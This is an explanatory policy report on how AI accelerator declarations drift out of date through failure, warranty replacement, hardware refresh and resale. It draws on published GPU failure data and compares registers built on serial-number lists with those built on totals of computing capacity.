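# Keeping AI chip declarations accurate through failure, repair, replacement and resale

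## What a chip declaration records and why it goes out of date

An AI chip declaration is a formal statement by a company or state listing the accelerators it holds, with their types and locations. Accelerators, usually just called chips, are processors built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of them at once. Researchers who study how governments might monitor that training have proposed declarations as a starting point, because a verifier, meaning a regulator or another state that wants to check compliance, first needs to know who holds the hardware. A declaration describes what the company or state holds on a single day, and it gradually becomes inaccurate as accelerators fail, go back to the maker, return with new parts, are replaced by newer models or change owners.

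In a simple invented example, a factory makes the silicon for one H100, a second firm packages it with memory, and a server manufacturer sells the finished machine to an operator, who installs it and enters the accelerator's serial number in a declaration. Fourteen months later the accelerator starts to produce errors. A technician removes it and sends it to the maker under warranty, and the maker ships a replacement with a different serial number. The maker repairs the original and supplies it to another customer, who runs it for two years and sells it to a broker. The broker sells it abroad to its last owner, who scraps it. The operator's declaration was accurate about this accelerator for fourteen months. If every holder has to declare, keeping the records accurate for the rest of its life takes nine more entries by five parties, not counting those for the replacement unit.

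"Chip" can mean a die, a module or a server. The die is the bare piece of silicon. The module, which is what "accelerator" normally means, is the board or package that carries the die and its memory. The server is the machine that holds several modules, often eight for H100s. An operator with 100,000 H100s in eight-module servers could truthfully declare 100,000 modules or 12,500 servers. A declaration that counted servers would not change when the operator swapped a faulty module.

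Accelerators also differ in power, so some proposals measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define the unit as the capacity of one Nvidia H100 in its SXM version: 989 trillion floating-point operations a second at 16-bit precision. They also express it as a Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score that takes numerical precision into account:

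TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The factor of two is there because each operation consists of a multiplication and an addition. An accelerator with twice the H100's score counts as two H100-equivalents.

### The stock equation

For any holder and any period:

closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

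The equation applies to each site and each chip type as well as to the company total. If a company moves 200 accelerators from one data centre to another and nobody records it, the company total will still be right, but the figures for both sites will be wrong.

Suppose an invented operator has 100,000 installed H100s and 4,000 spares, for an opening stock of 104,000. In one quarter it buys 2,000 accelerators, sells 1,500, sends 900 faulty ones to the maker, who keeps them, and receives 850 replacements. (These numbers are for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of real failure rates.) The true closing stock is 104,000 + 2,000 + 850 − 1,500 − 900 = 104,450. The closing stock on the operator's books depends on which of these events it enters.

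| Events the operator fails to enter | Closing stock in the books | Error in the total | Accelerators wrongly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104,450 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 returns to the maker | 105,350 | +900 | 900 gone but still listed |
| 850 replacements | 103,600 | −850 | 850 present but unlisted |
| Both the returns and the replacements | 104,500 | +50 | 900 gone but listed, 850 present but unlisted |

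If an operator records neither the accelerators it returns under warranty nor their replacements, its total at the end of the quarter is off by 50, about one part in 2,000. Comparing totals would probably not catch the error, even though the records are wrong for 1,750 accelerators. Warranty exchanges tend to produce this pattern because nearly every accelerator that leaves is replaced by another.

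A resale requires changes to both the seller's and the buyer's declarations. If the operator sells its 1,500 accelerators and forgets to remove them from its declaration, but the buyer adds them to its own, the two declarations together count 1,500 accelerators too many. If the operator removes them and the buyer doesn't add them, no declaration includes those 1,500 working accelerators.

### Overstatement and understatement

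A declaration overstates a holder's stock when it lists accelerators the holder no longer has, and understates it when it omits accelerators the holder has, for instance because nobody recorded a repaired or second-hand unit on arrival. Both errors can be honest, but understatement is the greater concern for a verifier because it is harder to detect. An inspector can ask to see any listed accelerator by its serial number and discover that it has gone, but the list gives the inspector no way to find an accelerator it omits. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a system for checking compliance with rules on AI training by inspecting accelerators, and warns that without a check on ownership a company could covertly acquire a large number and train on them without telling the verifier.

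The history of nuclear inspections supports the same conclusion. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the agency's comprehensive safeguards, but this finding is limited because it relies on the absence of such cases in the sources Baker consulted. The system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The analogy to chips is imperfect, as Baker acknowledges, because the production of high-end chips is highly concentrated, while uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively scattered. A hidden accelerator was therefore very likely recorded at a known factory, and a verifier who could trust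 every later record would know where it went missing.

Smugglers exploit the later entries. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the usual route. A shell company or distributor in a third country, often Malaysia, imports the accelerators legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Consignments range from a handful of accelerators to 10,000. The importer's records could be in perfect order until the company disappears.

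Such accelerators are harder to find by other means when there are fewer of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that the search may become quite difficult below 100. Intelligence services might therefore not find the 850 unlisted replacements if the operator in the example moved them to another building.

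A declaration that lists accelerators the owner no longer has can still do harm. If a working accelerator has changed hands, a stale entry under the old owner's name helps conceal the transfer. A false report of loss or destruction hides an accelerator just as effectively, which is why Shavit would have the verifier investigate any owner who reports a large number lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

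### Three proposals for a register

Shavit's "chip-owner directory" would start at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, the range that efficient AI accelerators need. Monitors would count output at these plants and follow the wafers and dies through packaging, and whoever last held a missing item would be responsible for it. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique identifier to that owner. Owners would then have to report changes, such as resale or damage, and inspectors would test the directory's accuracy by checking randomly chosen serial numbers. Shavit's account of the directory sets no deadline for these updates and does not define damage. A register that starts at the factory also cannot easily cover older chips. Shavit concedes that suppliers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them and that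 governments might be unable even to locate many.

Under Baker's hypothetical scheme, each state would notify an international organisation of the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip in its territory. It would do the same for the machines that make such chips, and would update this information regularly. Data-centre-quality chips would be allowed only in production facilities, data centres, storage facilities and facilities that destroy chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. The rule would cover broken chips too, and because repair shops are not on the list, they would presumably have to register as storage or production sites. Baker says expressly that the scheme is not a policy suggestion. It was meant to show that verification could rest mainly on methods that states had already accepted for nuclear arms.

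Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed rules. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Each state would submit a register of its "covered chip clusters" to a technical body within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and an updated register at least every 90 days after that. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the accelerators, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the connections between them.

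A cluster comes under these rules when its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Accelerators in different rooms still count as one cluster if a fast enough network links them or they work jointly on one task. Two eight-module H100 servers in one building are therefore exactly at the limit, and adding a third means all 24 accelerators must be registered. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly any hobbyist would spend. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the size at which the draft would require approval for training, and two years to perform 10²⁴, at which it would ban training outright. They treat the 16-H100 threshold as a best guess and think it might have to fall to eight.

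The operator in the example had 5,250 arrivals and departures in its 90-day quarter, so just before an update its last register could be behind by that many entries even if the operator was honest. The draft narrows this gap by requiring advance notice of planned transfers and by counting broken accelerators as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. The threshold leaves another gap. If the operator sold its 1,500 accelerators in lots of 15 to a hundred unconnected buyers, the technical body would have to approve the transfers, but none of the buyers would then hold enough to appear on a register. The draft relies on states to make "reasonable efforts" to notice if someone later combines such lots.

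### The legal position in December 2026

No known treaty requires a state or a company to declare its AI chips. The obligations Baker describes are hypothetical, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

In the United States the nearest equivalent is export control, which deals with shipments. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Commerce Department has broad authority to block or allow exports of advanced chips. The resulting records can mislead anyone who reads them as a count of the chips buyers hold. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

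On 16 November the department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Standard dates what is apparently the same measure to 17 November and describes it as a limit on shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Neither account mentions a duty on owners to report what they hold. Exporters probably have to report some things, since individual licences or the rule itself may carry reporting conditions, but a general, recurring declaration of stock does not appear to be required.

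The Chip Security Act would add a duty to track location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By November the Senate version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). But House and Senate leaders were still negotiating a common text after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering the chip bills. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up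 to 65%.

If the bill passes, chipmakers will have to track where their advanced processors are and tell the government when they suspect that some have reached prohibited users. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, lists the acceptable methods as site inspections, sworn company statements and signals that processors send when they connect. A sworn statement of where certain chips are is fairly close to a declaration, but the press accounts of the bill don't mention any requirement for holders to reconcile a total or record chips that the maker has replaced. Some operators will face location checks sooner by contract, because Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology.

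## How many accelerators fail and how many are replaced

Figures for how often AI accelerators fail differ more than twentyfold, mostly because researchers count different events. Nearly all the public data concern graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of accelerator that Nvidia makes. When a GPU develops a fault, its driver software usually logs an error. The fault may also interrupt the job, or program, that the GPU was running. If the fault persists, a technician may remove the module from its server. Some removed modules never return to the holder, because the maker keeps them or someone scraps them.

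Errors and interruptions are far more common than removals. A GPU can log the same error many times in a few seconds, and a training job that needs all its GPUs at once stops when any one of them fails, even if a restart clears the fault within minutes. Neither changes which accelerators the holder has. A removal changes the list of installed accelerators, but the total stock falls only when an accelerator leaves permanently. A removed module may be away for some time. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that, in a cluster of roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators that ran from March to August 2025, the schedule of the outside firms servicing the accelerators was the main limit on how fast the operator could repair servers.

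### Which faults need a new module

Memory faults are among the most common accelerator faults. A GPU's memory corrects a single flipped bit automatically, but it can't correct two flipped bits together (a double-bit error) or repeated flips at one address. Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100, handle these uncorrectable errors by row remapping, in which the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare at its next reset. It can replace up to 512 rows. Until the reset, the driver stops any program using the faulty address and blocks off that part of the memory so the GPU can keep working.

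On the H100s in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, remapping or containment dealt with 92% of uncorrectable errors (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025, *Story of Two GPUs*). One such recovery took 19 hours, but the same GPU returned to service afterwards. Remapping fails when the affected memory bank has no spare rows left (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*). Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly report this failure.

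A GPU can also lose its connection to the server's main processor, which engineers call "falling off the bus". The cause may be the driver, a loose connection or a contact that has failed after repeated heating and cooling. A reset sometimes restores the connection, and a technician can presumably refit a loose module without changing any serial number. But on Titan, an older supercomputer, the same symptom often indicated failing resistors on the GPU's circuit board and led to a replacement.

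Faults also occur on NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. Damaged GPUs, bad connectors or poor installation can cause them, so the part that needs replacing may not be a GPU. Delta's A100s logged 1,922 NVLink errors. The staff considered these largely benign, but they had a 54% chance of ending a job. The A100s also logged 3,857 errors in a small on-board processor that takes over some of the driver's work. Those usually ended the job, but a reset or reboot cleared them.

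ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had a similar mix of failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reproduces the company's breakdown of failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Memory errors accounted for 38.9% of the failures and GPUs detaching from their hosts for 2.0%. If ByteDance's GPUs recovered from memory errors about as well as Delta's did, the most common fault in its clusters rarely required a new module.

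### The Llama 3 calculation

The best-known failure figures for H100s come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model, which it described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The job ran on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Scaling these counts up to a year gives:

faulty GPUs only: 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 6.1% a year

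faulty GPUs and memory: (148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

Meta's table lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1% of interruptions, but its counts are 148 out of 419, which is 35.3%. The counts do add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the mistake, and the counts are the better starting point for repeating the calculation.

These rates are not a reliable basis for predicting that the invented operator with 100,000 installed H100s would replace 6,100 or 9,100 of them a year. Meta counted interruptions, not replacements, and several interruptions may have come from the same GPU. Some of the GPUs presumably returned to work after a reset. The count also omits GPUs that technicians removed without an interruption, for instance after a failed test between jobs. And 54 days early in the life of a new cluster may not represent a whole year. Most of these problems make 9.1% too high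 as an estimate of replacements, though counting the omitted removals would raise the estimate.

Later data from Meta show how far the two rates can differ. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if both jobs used eight-GPU servers. Memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions and faulty GPU computation only 7.4%. On the same assumption about servers, these two causes together interrupted the job about 3.2 times per 100 GPUs a year. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Meta filed some GPU faults under a separate heading for devices on the PCIe bus, which connects components inside a server.

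Faulty computation had once been the top cause of interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". An operator can therefore reduce interruptions by taking more GPUs out of service, so the interruption rate may fall as removals rise. In the same data, 37 interruptions due to wrong numerical results came from just seven servers, which confirms that the number of interruptions can't be used as a count of faulty machines.

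Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job with 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. If every failure required a new module, Meta would replace 29% of its GPUs each year.

### Replacements on Delta

The Delta study is more useful for declarations because it counts replacements. Cui, Patke and colleagues examined 448 A100s over 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025 (9.6 million GPU-hours), and 608 H100s over the last 146 days of that period (2.1 million GPU-hours). They searched the system logs for serious errors and merged identical messages from the same GPU that appeared within five seconds of each other. They then compared the errors with the scheduler's records to see which jobs had failed.

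This left 14,821 errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. More than half of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors came from the unit that manages access to memory, and a program can trigger one of these errors on sound hardware by requesting an invalid address. Over the same periods, the staff replaced four A100s, which no longer started, and two H100s, which had uncorrectable memory errors and had failed to remap the faulty rows. That is about 3,700 logged errors for every A100 replaced and 900 for every H100.

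The annual replacement rates are 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s, but both are very uncertain because so few accelerators were replaced. If the replacements were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s, so it isn't clear that H100s need replacing more often.

An H100 on Delta had an uncorrectable memory error every 88,768 hours on average, compared with every 283,271 hours for an A100. Cui and colleagues think the main reason is that each H100 has 96 GB of memory and each A100 only 40 GB. At the H100 rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 9,900 uncorrectable memory errors a year. Of the 24 errors on Delta's H100s, eight ended in a failed remapping, and only two GPUs could not be recovered. The team's earlier preprint, whose main results came from A100s and the less powerful A40s, concluded that GPU memory was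 over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU's hardware. The parts most likely to fail can evidently change between generations.

Delta may put less strain on its GPUs than a large training cluster does. Its A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, and water cooling kept both at around 40°C. The H100s were also part of Nvidia's GH200, which combines the GPU with a central processor in one module, so they may fail at a different rate from ordinary H100s. The six replacements exclude any made during testing, before Delta opened to users. Staff replaced faulty hardware in that phase, and serious errors occurred about ten times as often as they did later, so a new cluster's first declaration could need many corrections within weeks.

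### How a defect changed most of Titan's GPUs

The best-documented case of large-scale replacement is Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 GPUs at a time, but researchers recorded more than 30,000 individual units. A declaration that gave only the number installed could have stayed correct for nearly seven years while more than 11,000 additional GPUs entered the machine.

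Ordinary wear was only part of the reason. According to Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, GPU problems forced the laboratory to do three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed the 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed, 3,093 with double-bit errors and 1,127 by losing their connection to the host. The remaining GPUs, more than 10,000 and enough to fill over half the machine, arrived after the start of 2016, and few of them failed.

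*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that Titan's GPUs accumulated over 100,000 years of service in total, so their 4,220 failures come to roughly 4% a year. The rate for the older units alone must have been higher, because the newer ones added years of service but few failures. Lost connections were most frequent after about three and a half years, and double-bit errors peaked at around the same age and again later. An operator who projected Titan's early failure rate forward would have expected far too few replacements.

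Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct each GPU's history for *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations*. They took the serial numbers, positions, failure types and lifespans from inventory runs and logs of failure events. One entry records that the GPU with serial number 323512026108, in column 9 and row 1 of the machine room, lost its connection after 4.00 years. A failure log gives a date and a cause, whereas an inventory alone can only show that a unit disappeared between two counts.

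Some choices that suited the statisticians wouldn't suit a declaration. When a GPU had moved within Titan, Min and colleagues assigned it to the position where it had spent most of its service life, which removes the move from the record. Wang and colleagues counted only lost connections as failures and put GPUs with memory failures in the same group as those that had never failed. Under that rule, the older units would have 1,127 failures instead of 4,220.

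### Newer systems and large fleets

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, introduced systems that link a whole rack of GPUs. One of these, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 GPUs through a backplane of shared copper connections. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the backplane was still unreliable even after an extensive trial run, and that operators complained about poor tools for diagnosing its faults. Fixing such a fault may require only a new connector or cable, but when technicians can't tell which part has failed, they seem likely to pull some working GPUs as well. Operators have had more than a year since that report to reduce these problems, and there is no known public count of GPUs replaced in these racks.

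Faults that invalidated a GPU's memory or forced a reset were rare on a cluster of Blackwell GPUs that ran AI models for users, and presumably even fewer modules were replaced. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks on the cluster, which had 783 B200s and 135 RTX PRO 6000s. In 4,443 restarts, almost five per GPU, the software stopped but the GPUs and their memory contents remained usable. The median recovery took four minutes.

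Predicting faults may make removals more frequent. ByteDance has developed a system that uses past repair tickets to forecast GPU faults, so that staff can inspect, idle or replace a GPU before it interrupts a job. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that 80% of the system's alerts for row-remapping failures proved correct within two days. If staff removed every GPU that triggered such an alert, up to a fifth of the GPUs removed could still be working. Many of these would probably go back into service, possibly in a different server.

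Two broader figures are harder to interpret. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with the vendor needed to repair many of the failures. If the percentages refer to eight-GPU servers and each failure involved one GPU, they imply that 3% to 7.5% of GPUs fail each year. The true share would be lower, since other parts of a server fail too. Hoffman and Smith (2026), who work at Nvidia, remark in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. Read as a daily rate, that is 3.7% a year, but they offer it to illustrate scale, and it doesn't measure how many GPUs need replacing.

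### A working range for annual replacement

| Fleet | What the researchers counted | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s (Cui and colleagues) | GPUs replaced | 0.4 |
| Delta, H100s (Cui and colleagues) | GPUs replaced | 0.8 |
| Delta, H100s (Cui and colleagues) | Uncorrectable memory errors | 9.9 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | Interruptions from faulty computation or memory | about 3.2 |
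| Titan (Min and colleagues) | GPU failures, mostly in units with a known defect | about 4 |
| Meta, 16,384 H100s (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | Interruptions from faulty GPUs or memory | 9.1 |

In a large fleet of H100-class accelerators that has finished its initial testing, a reasonable estimate is that 1% to 5% will fail and be permanently replaced each year. This range is a judgement, because none of the large-fleet figures counts permanently removed modules. The lower end is a little above Delta's rates because GPUs in training clusters probably run under heavier load. The upper end is a little above Titan's average and well below the Llama 3 figure, which includes faults that a reset could clear. Total removals will be higher because some removed modules return to the fleet, but the available data don't show by how much.

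The example operator should therefore expect to replace 1,000 to 5,000 of its 100,000 installed H100s a year, or 250 to 1,250 a quarter. The 900 it returned to the maker in the earlier example correspond to an annual rate of 3.6%. A manufacturing defect could push the number far above this range, as one did on Titan, and the operator should then be able to show a recall notice or a repair programme.

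The range is most useful to a verifier for checking large holders. Even at the A100 rate on Delta, 100,000 accelerators would need about 360 replacements a year, so an operator of that size that reported none would almost certainly have left some out. A holder with 24 H100s would expect between 0.24 and 1.2 replacements a year, so a year without any would not be surprising.

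## Counting by serial number or by total computing capacity

The changes a verifier notices depend on whether the operator has to declare serial numbers or total computing capacity. When an operator exchanges a failed H100 for an identical one, it has to remove one serial number from its list and add another, but its total capacity stays the same. The total can also stay the same when the operator replaces old accelerators with fewer, faster ones, even though thousands of working accelerators have left.

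*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds a registry of chip locations in seven. It sorts the measures into broad categories, so some of the seven may not require serial numbers. The limits in such agreements are often on computing power, which a total of computing capacity measures more directly than a list of chips does.

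### What each form requires

A list has one entry for each accelerator, giving its serial number, type and location. The example operator would file 104,000 entries. To declare a total, it would multiply the number of accelerators of each type by each one's value in H100-equivalents and add up the results for each site. If all its accelerators were at one site, it would declare a single figure of 104,000 H100-equivalents.

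Declaring a total saves less work than this suggests, because the operator needs to know which accelerators it has before it can calculate the figure. It probably keeps the serial numbers anyway for warranty claims. The saving is mostly in reporting. In the quarter described earlier, 5,250 accelerators arrived or left, and an operator declaring a list would have to report every one. Declaring a total would mean changing one figure, from 104,000 to 104,450.

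Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it highly feasible to set up a registry of chip owners and locations in under a year, with an update at each sale. Finding existing chips would be harder, since there were already millions and Scher and Thiergart knew of nobody tracking them centrally. New chips are easier to register. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis estimated that a US registration requirement would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market. Tracking later sales between foreign companies would require much broader US powers, and the group expected allies to object to the surveillance.

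Unlike a list of serial numbers, a declared total requires a rule for converting chips into computing capacity. If an accelerator's speed doubles each time the bit length of its numbers is halved, its TPP score is the same at every precision. An accelerator designed mainly for short numbers will score higher at low precision, so two operators with identical hardware could declare different totals unless the rules specify which precision to use.

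### A refresh that leaves the total unchanged

Suppose the example operator removes 4,000 H100s and installs 1,000 newer accelerators, each worth four H100-equivalents.

before: 104,000 × 1 = 104,000

after: 100,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 4 = 104,000

The operator can truthfully declare the same total as before, and the declaration won't show that 4,000 working accelerators have left. The operator may have sold them legally or sent them to a secret site, but the verifier has no reason to ask. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 4,000 H100s could reach their proposed training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

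On a list of serial numbers, the same refresh appears as 4,000 departures and 1,000 arrivals. The verifier could also detect it if the operator declared the number of accelerators alongside their capacity, because the number would fall from 104,000 to 101,000. With *n* arrivals and *d* departures:

change in capacity: 4*n* − *d* = 0

change in number: *n* − *d* = −3,000

The only solution is *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 4,000. The verifier can reach it only by knowing that every arrival counts as four H100-equivalents and every departure is an H100. If several chip types arrived or left in the same quarter, many combinations would fit the same two figures.

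### Thousands of harmless discrepancies on a list

Now suppose the operator does not refresh its hardware but over a year returns 3,000 faulty H100s to the maker, which is the middle of the 1% to 5% range estimated earlier. The maker replaces each with another H100, so the operator's capacity is the same at the end of the year and a declared total would still be correct.

A verifier who compared January's list with December's stock would find 3,000 listed accelerators missing and 3,000 unlisted ones in their place. None of these 6,000 discrepancies reflects a change in the operator's computing power. If the operator had also secretly sold 50 H100s and bought 50 others to replace them, the verifier would have to trace 3,050 missing serial numbers to find the 50 that were sold.

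The verifier can avoid most of this work if the operator reports the old and new serial numbers together for each exchange. The 3,000 warranty exchanges then cancel out, leaving the 50 sales. Without such reports, the verifier has a detailed list but will find it hard to tell exchanges from sales. A planned refresh should cause less trouble, since the operator can report thousands of replacements in one batch.

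Failures can also affect the total, depending on whether the rules count broken accelerators. If only working accelerators count, the total falls with every failure and rises again when the replacement arrives. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken accelerators still count, so 900 faulty H100s on a shelf would add 900 to the total.

### Arguments about secrecy and cost

Few published proposals, if any, defend declaring only total computing capacity. The case for it comes mostly from objections to disclosing more. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which governments believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. The trade-off matters most if armies and intelligence agencies use the accelerators, as Harack and colleagues assume some will.

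A rival would learn more from lists of serial numbers than from totals of computing capacity. It could compare successive lists to work out how often the operator's accelerators fail and when the operator tends to replace them. If the lists also recorded the connections between accelerators, as the register that Scher and colleagues propose would, the rival could see which accelerators could train a model together.

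But a total for each site still reveals the site's location, which may be the more sensitive fact. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. Outsiders may therefore already know roughly how much capacity a company has overall, but they often don't know how much is at each site.

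Baker argues that governments have accepted similar disclosures before. Nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This is a good answer to the objection about locations, but it is less convincing for the commercial details in a serial list, which competitors could use even if no government considered them military secrets.

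Scher and colleagues describe a possible early stage of their agreement in which the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports that include the locations and capacities of data centres. The register with serial numbers comes later. This sequence is hypothetical, but it suggests that governments might agree to report total computing capacity before they agree to list individual chips.

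The argument about cost is weaker, because a total can be more expensive to check. Under Baker's scheme, inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers and count the accelerators in the server rooms to look for undeclared ones. With only a total, they would have no entries to sample and would have to count everything.

Baker also made a rough estimate of the economic output lost to inspections. Baker assumed, pessimistically, that AI chips accounted for the whole world economy and that examining one chip put 100 out of use for a day. The estimated loss was 0.006% of world output, about three times Baker's estimate for nuclear inspections.

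Serial numbers also prevent an operator from presenting the same accelerators twice. Suppose it declares 52,000 H100s at each of two sites but has secretly sold 4,000 from the second. Inspectors count 52,000 at the first site on Monday. The operator moves 4,000 of them to the second site overnight, and the inspectors count 52,000 there on Wednesday. If they had recorded serial numbers on Monday, they could have recognised the accelerators that had moved. Supporters of totals could reply that simultaneous visits or cameras at the exits would stop this, but both would make inspections more expensive and intrusive. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors use identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present and a count to confirm that none are missing.

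### Designs between a list and a total

An operator could declare how many accelerators it has of each type and age. The example operator might report 60,000 H100s made in 2023 and 44,000 made in 2024. In the refresh example, it would reduce its H100 total by 4,000 and add a line for the 1,000 newer accelerators. The ages help the verifier judge whether the change is plausible, since an operator would normally retire its oldest accelerators first and ought to explain why if it removed 4,000 recent ones instead.

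Warranty exchanges would change these figures only slightly, and only when the replacement chip was made in a different year from the original. The operator could still hide the removal of 4,000 H100s by buying 4,000 used ones of the same age. If the sellers also had to file declarations, the verifier might notice that they had declared 4,000 departures while the buyer's figures had not risen.

In another design, the operator declares only a total for each site and keeps the full list of serial numbers there. During a visit, inspectors choose entries by their position in the list, and the operator reveals only those serial numbers and shows the matching accelerators. The inspectors also pick some accelerators from the racks and ask for their entries, to find any that the list omits. To stop the operator from rewriting the list afterwards, the verifier can require a cryptographic commitment,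 which fixes the contents without disclosing them.

Even so, sampling the current list would miss the 4,000-for-1,000 refresh. The operator would have deleted the departed H100s and added the new accelerators, so every entry would be correct. Inspectors would have to sample the previous list as well. One in 26 of its entries would belong to an H100 that had left, and the operator would have to explain where it had gone. Two operators could also list the same accelerator, and inspectors who opened only a few entries from each list would be unlikely to notice.

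A verifier could also require lists for large sites and only totals for small ones. A relatively small number of facilities hold most of the accelerators, so a few lists would cover most of the stock. For similar reasons, Scher and colleagues suggest registering the largest clusters first: those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement costs rise as a threshold falls, because more companies and states have enough computing power to break the rules.

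But small sites can work together. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive, they think a state determined to break an agreement could afford it. Harack and colleagues likewise assume that training across several sites will lose little efficiency, so rules on AI development will have to cover small data centres too. If lists were compulsory only for sites above 10,000 H100s, the example operator could spread its 104,000 across 21 sites without having to file one. Applying the threshold to everything an operator owns would close this gap, unless several operators worked together under different names.

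### Which declaration suits which rule

| Declaration | After the 4,000-for-1,000 refresh | After 3,000 warranty exchanges | Rule it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity per site | No change | No change | Cap on capacity |
| Totals by type and age | 4,000 fewer H100s, 1,000 newer accelerators | Small shifts between ages | Cap on capacity, with a check on refreshes |
| Totals, with serial lists opened for a sample | Visible if inspectors sample the old list | Operator explains the sampled exchanges | Ban on diversion where secrecy matters |
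| Full serial list | 4,000 departures, 1,000 arrivals | 6,000 discrepancies unless reported in pairs | Ban on diversion |
| Lists for large sites, totals for small ones | Visible only at large sites | Discrepancies only at large sites | Limit on training runs, if small sites can't pool their accelerators |

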